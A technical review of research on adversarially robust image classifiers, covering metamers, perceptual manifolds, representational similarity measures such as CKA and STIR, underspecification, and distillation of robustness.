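A network that tells dogs from cats has no use for the colour of the carpet. According to information bottleneck theory, it should learn to discard it. The theory describes a good representation z of an input x with label y as one that minimises

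−I(z; y) + β · I(z; x)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets the cost of keeping information about the input. Robust networks should discard even more than standard ones, since they also give up non-robust features. Yet one can recover the carpet from their representations.

In *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021) resolve this by separating the information in a network's activations from the information in its weights. They build on earlier work by Achille and Soatto, who argued that good generalisation requires limiting what the weights store about the training data, whereas the activations may keep details the classifier doesn't use. The argument depends on the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each update from a few images. This noise makes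 the weights fluctuate throughout training, so a classifier cannot rely on any detail that the fluctuations would wipe out.

1. Add random noise to the trained weights, and look for the noise distribution Q that minimises the average loss plus β · KL(Q‖P). P is a broad distribution fixed in advance, and KL measures how far Q departs from it.
2. The value of KL(Q‖P) at the minimum is the information in the weights. It is large when the network works only with precisely set weights.
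3. The best noise is approximately Gaussian. It is small for weights that strongly affect the loss and large for the rest.
4. Run the network with this noise in its weights. Whatever the activations still reveal about the image is the effective information.

If the colour of the carpet shifts an activation by 0.001 while noise in the weights shifts it by 0.1, the classifier can never use the colour. An inversion can use it once the weights are fixed after training. The colour is then in the activations but not in the effective information.

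Terzi and colleagues connect this to adversarial training through a matrix S, which describes how sensitive the representation is to each direction of change in the input. For a small budget ε, the worst perturbation changes the representation's distribution by about (ε²/2)·λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of S. Random noise of the same size changes it by about ε²/2 times the average eigenvalue. If one of 1,000 eigenvalues is 100 and the rest are zero, the average is 0.1, so the worst perturbation has about 1,000 times the effect of random noise. This helps explain why training with random noise gives so little robustness. An approximate formula also links lower sensitivity to less effective information. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the weights tolerated more noise as ε increased, so they held less information.

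However, effective information depends on the product of the eigenvalues, and reducing the largest one doesn't guarantee a smaller product. The account also explains how a classifier can be invertible, but not why the images recovered from robust networks look right while those from standard networks do not. Teterwak and colleagues found that when they added random noise to the class scores, reconstructions from the robust network changed less than those from the standard one, so its information about the image was less fragile. This seems at odds with the account, though the two findings don't strictly conflict, because noise in the scores is different from noise in the weights.

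Terzi and colleagues also found that adding noise to the weights once, before an inversion, produced better pictures and let the search converge in about 200 steps instead of about 8,000. A poor inversion may therefore result from a poor search, even when the representation contains the information.

### Testing whether people recognise the images

In most of these studies, the researchers judged the pictures themselves. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead ran controlled experiments using metamers. These are images that a network represents almost identically to a given photograph, though the two may look different to people. If a network ignored only the differences that people ignore when they recognise objects, every metamer of a dog photograph would look like a dog.

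They chose 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, chair and truck. For each one, they started from random noise and ran 24,000 steps of gradient descent to match the photograph's activations at a chosen layer. They kept the resulting image, or metamer, only if its activations were closer to the photograph's than those of randomly paired training images were to each other, and if the network put the metamer and the photograph in the same category. Online participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. About 20 people took part in each of the 12 experiments, and 270 in total passed the attention checks.

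For all ten standard networks in the main tests, people recognised metamers from the early layers well. Recognition fell at later layers and was close to chance, about 6 per cent, at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The decline is partly built into such networks, because once a layer gives two images the same activations, no later layer can separate them. But the late metamers could still have been recognisable if the networks had ignored only differences within a category, such as those between one dog and another. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on images with altered textures to make them rely more on shape.

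Adversarial training made metamers from the late layers significantly easier to recognise, for both ResNet-50 and AlexNet and at every perturbation budget tested, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Feather and colleagues also added a preference for smoothness to the search on a standard AlexNet, which helped less than adversarial training did. These results are good evidence that robust networks' invariances are closer to people's, and they support the earlier judgments that researchers made by eye.

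For every robust network, people still recognised metamers from late layers less well than the original photographs, even though the task was lenient: they chose among 16 icons, so they could answer correctly even when the picture was badly distorted. The results for speech were similar. People heard metamers of two-second recordings and picked the middle word from a list of 793. They generally did better when the network was adversarially trained, but many metamers from late layers were still unintelligible.

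Greater robustness didn't reliably make metamers more recognisable. Across 26 image networks, the correlation between robustness and the recognisability of final-layer metamers was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. An adversarial example shows that a network responds to a difference people ignore, while an unrecognisable metamer shows that it ignores a difference people notice. Adversarial training directly penalises only sensitivity to small changes, so its effect on metamers is indirect, and nobody has fully explained it.

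Like people, other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers made for a standard ResNet-50 and did better with those made for adversarially trained networks. Across 219 layers from many networks, people's recognition of a layer's metamers correlated closely with other networks' recognition of them. A standard network's invariances therefore seem to be largely specific to that network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of them. Inverted images can therefore also be used to compare networks.

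Feather and colleagues point out that even a network that simply copied its input would pass, because its only metamers would be the photographs themselves. The search also doesn't sample a network's metamers evenly, so differences between networks might partly reflect which metamers the search tends to find.

### The set of images a network assigns to a class

A metamer has to match thousands of activations at most layers. A looser condition is that the network should be confident of the class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class c as the set of all images x for which

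p(c|x) > 0.9

and estimate how many dimensions it has. To sample the set for "cat", they start from uniform random noise, follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", keep the pixel values within their permitted range, and stop once the probability passes 0.9.

Their main estimate of dimension is the participation ratio. From many samples, one computes the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the principal axes, the perpendicular directions that best describe how the samples spread out. The ratio is

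(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

One estimate of the number of dimensions is 3 for three equal variances, but about 1.04 for variances of 100, 1 and 1, because nearly all the variation then lies along one axis. The other estimate uses each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, which become almost equal when there are many dimensions. It gives only a lower bound here, because an accurate value would require far too many samples.

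Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Photographs of one class had a participation ratio of about 10, while a standard network's set for the same class had one of about 3,060. Neighbour-based estimates were about 20 for the photographs and at least 500 for the network's set. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with roughly 20 for photographs. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, gave similar results, and the figure was as high for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that it causes adversarial examples, because a set that fills nearly the whole space comes close to every image.

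They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. The most robust networks still averaged about 250. The table shows four of the networks, with accuracy measured under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255.

| Accuracy under attack (%) | Participation ratio | Classes with recognisable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,060 on average | none |
| 43.2 | from 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | none |
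| 60.0 | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | dog, horse |
| 71.1 | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | horse, dog, deer |

For the last two networks, the table gives only the classes whose samples people could recognise. The other samples mostly looked like noise, even though the networks were over 90 per cent confident about them. Engstrom and colleagues produced recognisable inversions, some of which also started from noise, but their method matches 2,048 activations. That is a much stricter condition than raising one probability to 0.9, where Salvatore and colleagues stop. The two studies also used different networks, datasets and norms.

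The set of images above the threshold has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense for every network, because a network's output changes continuously with its input and any image above the threshold therefore has a small neighbourhood of images that are also above it. The participation ratio instead measures how the samples spread out. Uniform noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. A standard network needs only a slight change to become confident, so its samples stay close to the noise they started from, and one would expect a ratio near 3,060. For a robust network, the search has to move the samples much further from the noise, which changes how they spread out.

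This weakens the support from a second test, in which sets with lower dimension also lay further from random starting images. The squared distance ranged from nearly zero to about 600. If the participation ratio is low largely because the search ended far from its starting image, the two measurements aren't independent. The confidence threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for robust networks. Standard networks are often over 95 per cent confident about real photographs, while robust ones are typically only 60 to 70 per cent confident about those they label correctly, so the threshold excludes most of the photographs a robust network gets right.

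The samples show that most robust networks remain highly confident about images that mean nothing to people, which agrees with the gap Feather and colleagues measured. But a correlation across 18 networks doesn't establish that a large set of confidently classified images causes fragility, since adversarial training could reduce both the set's size and the fragility.

### Other measures of likeness to human vision

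If robust networks are closer to human vision, networks that resemble human vision in other ways might also be more robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this on 118 networks in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They took the networks' scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library that compares networks with primate brain recordings and human behaviour, and also scores them on engineering tasks such as recognising distorted images. They then measured each network's accuracy under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ budgets of up to 1/255.

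The overall relation was weak. Average agreement with brain recordings explained at most 13 per cent of the variance in robust accuracy, a correlation of about 0.36. Agreement with human behaviour explained 7.1 per cent at the smallest budget and had no significant relation at the larger ones. Performance on engineering tasks explained the most, up to 27 per cent. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, particularly those that measure how brain areas respond to textures or whether a network classifies images by shape when shape and texture conflict. However, with 106 benchmarks and three budgets, some high correlations would arise by chance.

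Salvatore and colleagues use "alignment" to mean a different measurement, so these results don't contradict theirs. Feather and colleagues had also found that a network's brain scores did little to predict whether people could recognise its metamers. Hoak and colleagues used perturbation budgets of at most an eighth of the usual 8/255, so their study mainly distinguishes slightly robust networks from fragile ones.

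They also had to drop seven networks with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex, because AutoAttack did not run properly on them, and they suspect that earlier tests overstated how robust such networks are. Feather and colleagues had compared an AlexNet of this type with another modified AlexNet. The two appeared equally robust, but the first had much less recognisable metamers, which Feather and colleagues took as further evidence that robustness alone does not determine how recognisable a network's metamers are. That comparison is less convincing if the first network's robustness was overstated, but the weak correlation among their 25 adversarially trained networks does not depend on it.

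## Comparing separately trained networks to study underspecification

Metamers made for a standard network are usually unrecognizable to other networks, and adversarial training reduces this problem. Robust networks may therefore resemble one another more than standard ones do. If so, a robustness constraint would reduce underspecification by narrowing the range of networks that training can produce. Researchers test this by training several networks separately and comparing their responses to the same images.

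### Fifty networks with the same test score

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They tested the networks on ordinary photographs and on two stress tests, ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. ImageNet-C contains the same photographs with artificial damage, and they used the most severe level. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

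| Test images | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |

The drop in mean accuracy could come from a fault that all 50 networks share. The evidence for underspecification is the spread in accuracy across the networks, which was about 24 times as large on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Picking the network with the best ordinary test score would not have helped, because that score did not reliably correlate with accuracy on the damaged images.

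The networks' accuracies varied less on ObjectNet, but two networks gave different labels to 50.9 per cent of its images, compared with 24.5 per cent of ordinary photographs from the same classes. Some of that increase is expected, because networks that are wrong more often have more chances to be wrong in different ways. This also complicates comparisons of robust networks.

A larger network didn't remove the variation. D'Amour and colleagues took one that had already learned from a much bigger collection of photographs and fine-tuned it 30 separate times. The standard deviation of the scores was again about 0.1 points on the ordinary test, but it was 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. Changing the seed reaches only some of the possible solutions, so they treat their results as a conservative estimate of underspecification.

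### What decides which features a network uses

The choice among equally good solutions is not entirely random. Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, built datasets in which each input has two channels, like the colour channels of a photograph, and either channel is enough to predict the label. A channel contains

x = m·y·v + w

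where y is the label (+1 or −1), v is a direction in the space of pixel values, m is the strength of the signal, and w is noise with no component along v.

They chose v based on the network's sensitivity before training. Averaged over random starting weights, its output is more sensitive to changes along some directions than others. They gave the two channels signals of strength 1 and 0.5, trained a ResNet-18, and then set one channel to zero to see whether the network used it. For many pairs of directions, the network used only the channel whose direction it had been more sensitive to before training. Changing the directions rotates the data without changing the strength of either signal, but it changed which signal the network used.

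In another experiment, they divided CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and added a fourth channel from which a linear classifier could predict the group. A fully connected network always used the added channel. Two convolutional networks used it when its direction was one they were already sensitive to, and otherwise used only the photographs, although this gave lower test accuracy and presumably required a more complicated function. This seems to conflict with the common conjecture that networks prefer the simplest solution, which here is to use the added channel.

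Architecture therefore partly determines which features a network uses when the data allow several. Two networks that differ only in their random seed may use the same features because they have the same inductive biases, so similarity between different architectures is stronger evidence that a constraint has narrowed the choice of features.

### Forcing networks to use different features

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, looked for alternative solutions deliberately instead of leaving them to chance. They trained several networks with the same architecture on the same data, and penalised any two of them for responding to the same changes in an image. For networks f₁ and f₂, the penalty at image x is

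cos²( ∇ₓf₁(x), ∇ₓf₂(x) )

which is zero when the two input gradients are at right angles. If someone then makes a tiny random change to the image, the effect on one network's output reveals nothing about the effect on the other's.

If this were the only penalty, the networks could satisfy it with gradients that differ only in directions that lead away from realistic images, and still give the same answer to every real photograph. Teney and colleagues therefore estimated the data manifold and added a second penalty for the distance between each gradient and its projection onto that manifold. Srinivas and colleagues proposed that robust training has a similar effect on gradients, though Teney and colleagues didn't use adversarial attacks.

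In one task, three networks answered questions about pictures. They gave identical answers to most questions in the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the pictures. When asked whether the man to the right of a hammer was wearing glasses, all three wrongly answered yes, each using different visual evidence. Agreement on a prediction is therefore weak evidence that two networks use the same features.

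Some networks trained this way did better than ordinary ones on data from a different distribution. Their scores on ordinary test data couldn't be used to tell which ones, so choosing among them required examples from the new distribution or knowledge of the task. Teney and colleagues treat the number of networks one can train under both penalties as a sign of how underspecified the task is. This is more useful than their formal definition, which requires every pair of models in a set to disagree on nearly all inputs from the new distribution. With only two possible labels, no set of three models can meet that requirement, because at least two of them must agree on each input.

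### How a robustness constraint could narrow the choice

Adversarial training restricts the solutions in a different way, and the two-channel dataset makes the effect easy to calculate. Consider linear classifiers that use only the two signals, of strength 1 and 0.5. If a classifier's weights point at an angle θ from the first signal towards the second, every input lies at a distance of

cos θ + 0.5 · sin θ

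from the boundary between the classes. An ℓ2 attacker needs a budget larger than this to change the answer. A classifier that uses only the first channel withstands changes up to 1, one that uses only the second withstands changes up to 0.5, and the best combination, at about 27 degrees, withstands changes up to 1.12.

With no attacker, every angle in a range of 180 degrees gives perfect accuracy. An attack budget of 0.8 narrows that range to about 89 degrees and rules out classifiers that use only the second channel. A budget of 1.1 narrows it to about 21 degrees, so all the remaining classifiers combine the channels in similar proportions.

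Something similar may happen in deep networks. The original universality hypothesis holds that all networks trained for a task are highly similar, but the experiments on random seeds make a strict version hard to believe. *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) proposed a modified universality hypothesis, which holds that a sufficient robustness constraint leads different architectures to similar representations. If this is right, researchers could study one robust network in detail and expect the findings to apply to others.

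### Centered kernel alignment

To test the hypothesis one needs a number for representational similarity. Comparing activations one by one doesn't work, because two networks may compute the same things in a different order or have layers of different sizes. The usual measure is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Feed the same N images to both networks, and write the representations as the rows of two matrices, R and R′. Subtract each column's mean, so that every neuron averages zero, and compute

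CKA(R, R′) = ‖R′ᵀR‖²_F / ( ‖RᵀR‖_F · ‖R′ᵀR′‖_F )

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of R′ᵀR measures how strongly one neuron from each network vary together across the images. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Reordering the neurons, rotating the representations or multiplying them all by a constant makes no difference.

CKA can be high for networks that use different features, if those features tend to occur together. Jones's blog post *A better index of similarity* gives the example of one network with a neuron that detects cats' ears and another with a neuron that detects cats' tails. If 40 of 100 photographs show both ears and a tail, five show only ears, five only a tail, and 50 neither, the correlation between the two neurons is about 0.80. With one neuron per network, CKA is the square of the correlation, or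 about 0.64, although the networks share no features.

### Removing features that occur together

Jones and colleagues dealt with this by comparing networks on inverted images, starting each search from a seed photograph of a different class from the target. If the target is a cat and the seed is a toucan, inverting the tail network should produce a toucan with a cat's tail. Nothing in the search favors adding cat ears, because they would not bring the representation any closer to the target's. When both networks process this picture, only the tail neuron fires. Over many random pairs of photographs, features that the inverted network does not use no longer correlate with the target's class, so CKA on the new images should reflect only the features that network uses.

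The average CKA across nine architectures trained on ImageNet was 0.67 on ordinary photographs, and correcting the measurement by using inverted images made it much lower. But according to the blog post, making a network more robust increased its similarity to every other architecture, regardless of how robust the other network was.

Some of this pattern follows from the method. Inverting a standard network hardly changes the toucan picture, so a robust network will still represent it as a toucan, even if both networks use some of the same visible features. A low score on images made with a standard network therefore partly reflects the fragility of standard networks. The high scores between robust networks of different architectures are more informative, because the search has to change the picture visibly to fool a robust network, and the method doesn't guarantee that another network will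 respond to those changes in the same way.

Jones and colleagues also found that the representations of robust networks overlap asymmetrically with those of standard networks of many architectures, and describe the two as highly entangled. A closely related measure quantifies this asymmetry.

### Measuring shared invariances

An invariance of a neural network is a change to the input that leaves the network's representation the same. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) introduced a measure of how far one network shares another network's invariances, called similarity through inverted representations (STIR).

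1. Take a batch X of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.
2. For each image, start from random noise and make a metamer for a reference network m₁. The metamers form a second batch, X′.
3. Feed both batches to another network, m₂, and compute CKA between the two sets of representations it produces:

STIR(m₂|m₁) = CKA( m₂(X), m₂(X′) )

4. Repeat with new batches and average the results.

If the score is close to 1, m₂ represents the pictures in X′ much as it represents the originals, so it shares most of m₁'s invariances. The score can depend on which network is the reference. For example, a network that gives the same output for every input has all the invariances of any other network, but a network whose output varies doesn't have all the invariances of the constant one. Ordinary CKA gives the same score in both directions, so it cannot show this difference.

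Jones's post describes the two groups' measures as the same, but the formulas differ slightly. Jones and colleagues compare two networks on the inverted images, while Nanda and colleagues compare one network's representations of the original and inverted images.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks with different random seeds. The robust ones had an ℓ2 training budget of 1. The last column shows how often the two networks assign an image from X′ to the same class. Where both networks had the same kind of training, the table gives results for both directions.

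| Reference network | Tested network | CKA, ordinary images | STIR | Same class for X′ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 52.1 and 34.7 |
| Robust | Robust | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 89.1 and 90.1 |
| Robust | Standard | 0.536 | 0.509 | 55.5 |
| Standard | Robust | 0.536 | 0.405 | 14.0 |

The two standard networks are slightly more similar than the two robust ones when measured by ordinary CKA. But STIR shows that the robust networks ignore largely the same changes to their inputs, while the standard networks don't.

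The last two rows show the asymmetry. When pictures were made with a robust network, a standard network put them in the same class as the robust one 55.5 per cent of the time. When pictures were made with a standard network, a robust network agreed with it close to 10 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The low figure isn't surprising, because robust networks are bound to ignore many of the faint patterns in pictures made with a standard network. The higher figure is evidence that standard networks respond to many of the features that robust networks use. Studying a robust network may therefore reveal part of what a standard network has learned.

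Robust networks agree on pictures found by an undirected search, but a search for differences can still find many pictures on which they disagree. Nanda and colleagues also searched for pictures that the reference network represented like the originals but the tested network represented as differently as possible. In this worst case, STIR fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the two robust networks.

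Standard networks shared more invariances in their early layers than in their later ones, while adversarially trained networks shared a similarly high level of invariances in all layers. Cianfarani and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning Through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, likewise found that layers are less specialised in robust networks than in standard ones. Adversarial training also increased STIR between different architectures, and between a network trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

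The method of robust training mattered too. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with ordinary adversarial training, TRADES or MART. The last two methods explicitly balance accuracy against robustness. The networks had similar clean and robust accuracy, but STIR between networks trained by different methods was typically only about 0.5. Ordinary adversarial training and TRADES produced more similar networks than the other pairs of methods. Two robust networks trained the same way differed far less, so chance cannot explain the gap. This is a serious problem for a strong version of the hypothesis, because networks with the same level of robustness can evidently have different invariances.

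### Similar representations, different predictions

Most of the evidence so far concerns representations. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) also compares predictions on ordinary images, where universal networks should nearly always agree.

They used seven convolutional architectures on the full ImageNet dataset (ImageNet1k) and on CIFAR-10, and four on ImageNet100, a subset with 100 classes. The ℓ2 training budgets were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, except on CIFAR-10, where the largest was 1 because the images are smaller. They compared only networks with the same dataset and budget, first on ordinary images and then on images inverted from one network in each pair.

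CKA has known weaknesses (for example, a few images can dominate its score), so Klabunde and colleagues added three other measures of representational similarity. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Jaccard similarity compares each image's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks. If five of the ten are the same, there are 15 distinct neighbours in total, so the score is 5/15, or 0.33. Representation topology divergence compares the overall shape of the two sets of points. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or rescaling the representations doesn't affect any of the four measures.

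On ordinary images, the networks' predictions agreed less often as the budget grew. Their class probabilities did not converge either, and the similarity of these probabilities varied more between pairs of networks. On inverted images, the trend reversed, and robust networks agreed more than standard ones.

Representations of inverted images also became more similar as robustness increased, on all three datasets and by all four measures. With ordinary images, similarity increased consistently only on ImageNet1k. On ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only Jaccard similarity correlated significantly with robustness. Similarity was high at every budget on ImageNet100 but not on CIFAR-10.

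These exceptions weaken the claim that the effect is general, though both tests have limitations. The ImageNet100 comparison used four architectures, which gives only six pairs at each budget, and their representations were already similar without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, two standard wide residual networks reached only about 83 per cent accuracy, far below that of Mądry and colleagues' wide network. At a budget of 1, clean accuracy ranged from 57.5 to 86.1 per cent across architectures. Networks that differ this much in accuracy may well have different representations.

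ImageNet1k is more puzzling, because representations became more alike there while predictions became less alike. This could be because the average similarity hides a group of images with very different representations. Klabunde and colleagues tested this at a budget of 3 by separating the images on which two networks agreed from those on which they disagreed. By three of the four measures, the networks' representations were more similar on the images where they disagreed. By Jaccard similarity they were less similar, but the difference was less than one neighbour out of ten.

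The remaining possibility is that the networks differ in the classifier, which turns representations into labels. Suppose two networks compute the same two activations, a₁ and a₂, for every image. Network A labels an image "cat" if a₁ − a₂ is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Network B does the same using a₁ − 3a₂.

| Activations | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 3, cat | 1, cat |
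| (1, 4) | −3, dog | −11, dog |
| (2, 1) | 1, cat | −1, dog |

Both classifiers could fit training data of images like the first two, yet they classify the third differently. The representations would be identical under all four measures, because none of the measures depends on the classifier.

To test this explanation on ImageNet1k, Klabunde and colleagues replaced the classifiers of their most robust networks with new linear ones trained on the existing representations. The new classifiers were less accurate and less robust, but agreed with one another more than the original classifiers of either the robust or the standard networks did. The exceptions were pairs involving ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that representations may become similar only late in training, leaving the original classifiers too little time to converge.

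The experiment shows that robust representations can support more consistent predictions. It doesn't show that robustness is the reason, because the published comparison doesn't include retrained classifiers for standard networks. All the new classifiers learned from the standard training images with the same simple procedure, and that alone might have made them agree more. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that some parts of robust networks are universal and others are not, and they recommend using another kind of experiment to check any finding based on representational similarity.

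### Whether lower accuracy explains the disagreement

Robust networks make more mistakes on clean images, which gives them more opportunities to disagree. If two networks have accuracies a and b, they can agree on at most a share

1 − |a − b|

of the images, which happens when they disagree only where one is right and the other wrong because of the gap in accuracy. At the other extreme, they must both be right on at least a + b − 1 of the images, if that is above zero, and could disagree on all the rest.

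On ImageNet1k, standard ResNet-50 and VGG-16 networks had accuracies of 75.8 and 73.7 per cent, so they could agree on between 49.5 and 97.9 per cent of the images. Robust versions trained with a budget of 3 had accuracies of 62.8 and 56.8 per cent, so the range was 19.6 to 94.0 per cent, with the upper limit hardly changed. Klabunde and colleagues found that the observed agreement was well below such upper limits, so the networks disagree more than their lower accuracy requires.

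But lower accuracy could explain much of the decline. If the mistakes of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were unrelated, both networks would be right on about 56 per cent of the images without adversarial training and on 36 per cent at a budget of 3. Klabunde and colleagues also found that when agreement is measured by where it falls between its lowest and highest possible values, it rises with robustness. They caution that the lowest possible value is unrealistic, but the result makes it hard to conclude from falling agreement alone that robust networks are diverging.

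Confidence may be another factor, since Salvatore and colleagues found that robust networks are typically much less confident than standard ones. If the two highest class scores are close, a small difference between classifiers is enough to change the label. A comparison with standard networks trained to the same lower accuracy would help separate these effects. The retrained classifiers were less accurate than the originals but agreed more, so lower accuracy need not reduce agreement.

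None of this rescues strict universality. Robust networks with very similar representations still label many ordinary photographs differently, whatever causes it.

### Whether the shared features are the right ones

When robust networks converge, shared training data may be part of the reason. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* reports that separately trained networks become more similar when they share more of their training data or task structure. Jones and colleagues and Klabunde and colleagues each compared networks trained on the same images and classes. The shared data could explain much of the similarity they found, but not why it rose with the budget, because the data were the same at every budget. Nanda and colleagues' comparison of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also suggests that robust training has an effect of its own.

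A robustness constraint may not favour the features a person wants a network to use. In the two-channel dataset, a budget of 0.8 rules out relying on the weaker signal alone, whatever the signals depict. If the stronger signal came from the sky behind an aeroplane and the weaker one from the aeroplane, the constraint would exclude the classifier that looks only at the aeroplane, and robust networks with different architectures could all learn to rely on the sky.

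Even when robust networks have invariances in common, people may lack them, as their difficulty with robust networks' metamers suggests.

If the networks converged on the wrong feature, the mistake would also be harder to find. If every network relies on the sky, retraining with new seeds won't reveal the mistake, and the networks' agreement will look like evidence that they are right.

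## Teacher-student experiments with robust models

When two separately trained networks turn out alike, it is hard to tell why. Distillation allows a more direct experiment because one network learns from the other, so the experimenter can pick a teacher with a known property and check whether the student has it too. Accuracy is a poor choice because the student could have become accurate from the labels alone. A robust teacher's resistance to attack and its interpretable gradients are more useful. Ordinary training produces neither, so a student that has one of them without having trained on attacked images probably got it from the teacher.

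### Students that see only clean images

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*. Their students learned to match a teacher's outputs on clean images, at a temperature of 30, without seeing the true labels. One student was a ResNet-18 and the other was a MobileNetV2, which has about a fifth as many weights. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network labelled correctly, without an attack and under a 20-step PGD attack of 8/255.

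| Teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, attacked | Student | Student, clean | Student, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 94.8 | 0.0 | ResNet-18 | 94.9 | 0.0 |
| Standard ResNet-18 | 94.8 | 0.0 | MobileNetV2 | 93.5 | 0.0 |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 76.5 | 44.5 | ResNet-18 | 76.1 | 40.1 |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 76.5 | 44.5 | MobileNetV2 | 76.9 | 38.2 |
| Robust wide network | 84.4 | 45.8 | MobileNetV2 | 92.5 | 5.5 |
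| Wide network, TRADES | 84.9 | 56.6 | MobileNetV2 | 85.6 | 21.7 |

The students of the robust ResNet-18 kept most of its robustness, although they were not trained on how its outputs change when an image is altered slightly. This is plausibly because the teacher's outputs vary between photographs according to the features it uses. If the teacher gives one cat a probability of 0.6 and another 0.9, the student has to learn features that account for the difference, and the teacher's own robust features do so best. Training on the teacher's outputs for more images helped. Random flips and crops raised the MobileNetV2 student's accuracy on attacked images from 32.1 to 38.2 per cent, while adding images built to fool the teacher raised it only to 38.3 per cent.

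The wide teachers were at least as robust as the ResNet-18 but passed on much less robustness to their students. One of these students was eight percentage points more accurate on clean images than its teacher, so it can't have been reproducing what the teacher computes. Perhaps the wide network had fitted the training photographs so closely that its outputs on them nearly matched the true labels, in which case the student's training was more or less ordinary. On CIFAR-100, a wide teacher with 28.4 per cent accuracy under attack produced a student with 1.3 per cent.

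### Why the labels matter

In *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) concluded that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness. They distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and attacked both with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.003, less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Under attack, the teacher's accuracy was 59.4 per cent and the student's was 1.5 per cent. A ResNet-18 trained without a teacher had an accuracy of 2.0 per cent.

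Most of the conflict between the two studies comes from how much weight they give the teacher's outputs relative to the true labels. In the distillation loss, the teacher's outputs have weight α and the true labels have weight 1 − α. Shao and colleagues set α to 0.5, while Goldblum and colleagues normally set it to 1, which removes the labels. In an appendix, Goldblum and colleagues lowered α for the MobileNetV2 student trained with the robust ResNet-18 teacher.

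| α | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9 | 38.2 |
| 0.99 | 82.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.95 | 91.6 | 9.7 |
| 0.9 | 92.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 92.1 | 2.7 |

Giving the labels a weight of just 0.01 reduced the student's robustness by ten points. The student also became more accurate than its teacher on clean images, so it must have been using features that the teacher doesn't use, and its loss of robustness suggests that these were non-robust. The temperature had little effect. With α at 1, accuracy under attack was 35.4 per cent at a temperature of 1 and between 38 and 39 per cent at temperatures from 10 to 100.

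Shao and colleagues also used a different teacher for CIFAR-10, a wide network trained with TRADES. A teacher of this type passed on only part of its robustness to Goldblum and colleagues' student, even without labels. Some robustness did transfer to Shao and colleagues' MobileNetV2 student, which classified 42.7 per cent of images correctly under a weak attack of 1/255, compared with 7.4 per cent for the same network trained without a teacher. The two studies are therefore fairly consistent on CIFAR-10. A student can inherit robustness through clean images, but training on labels as well removes most of it. The ImageNet result doesn't show what a student would inherit from the teacher's outputs alone, because the labels were always present.

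To remedy this, Goldblum and colleagues attacked the student during training and made it match, on the attacked image, the teacher's output for the clean one. Their MobileNetV2 student then reached 50.2 per cent accuracy under attack, more than its ResNet-18 teacher. But a student trained the same way from a standard ResNet-18, which has no robustness to pass on, still reached 44.6 per cent. Most of the robustness in adversarial distillation evidently comes from the attacks, so it reveals much less about the teacher.

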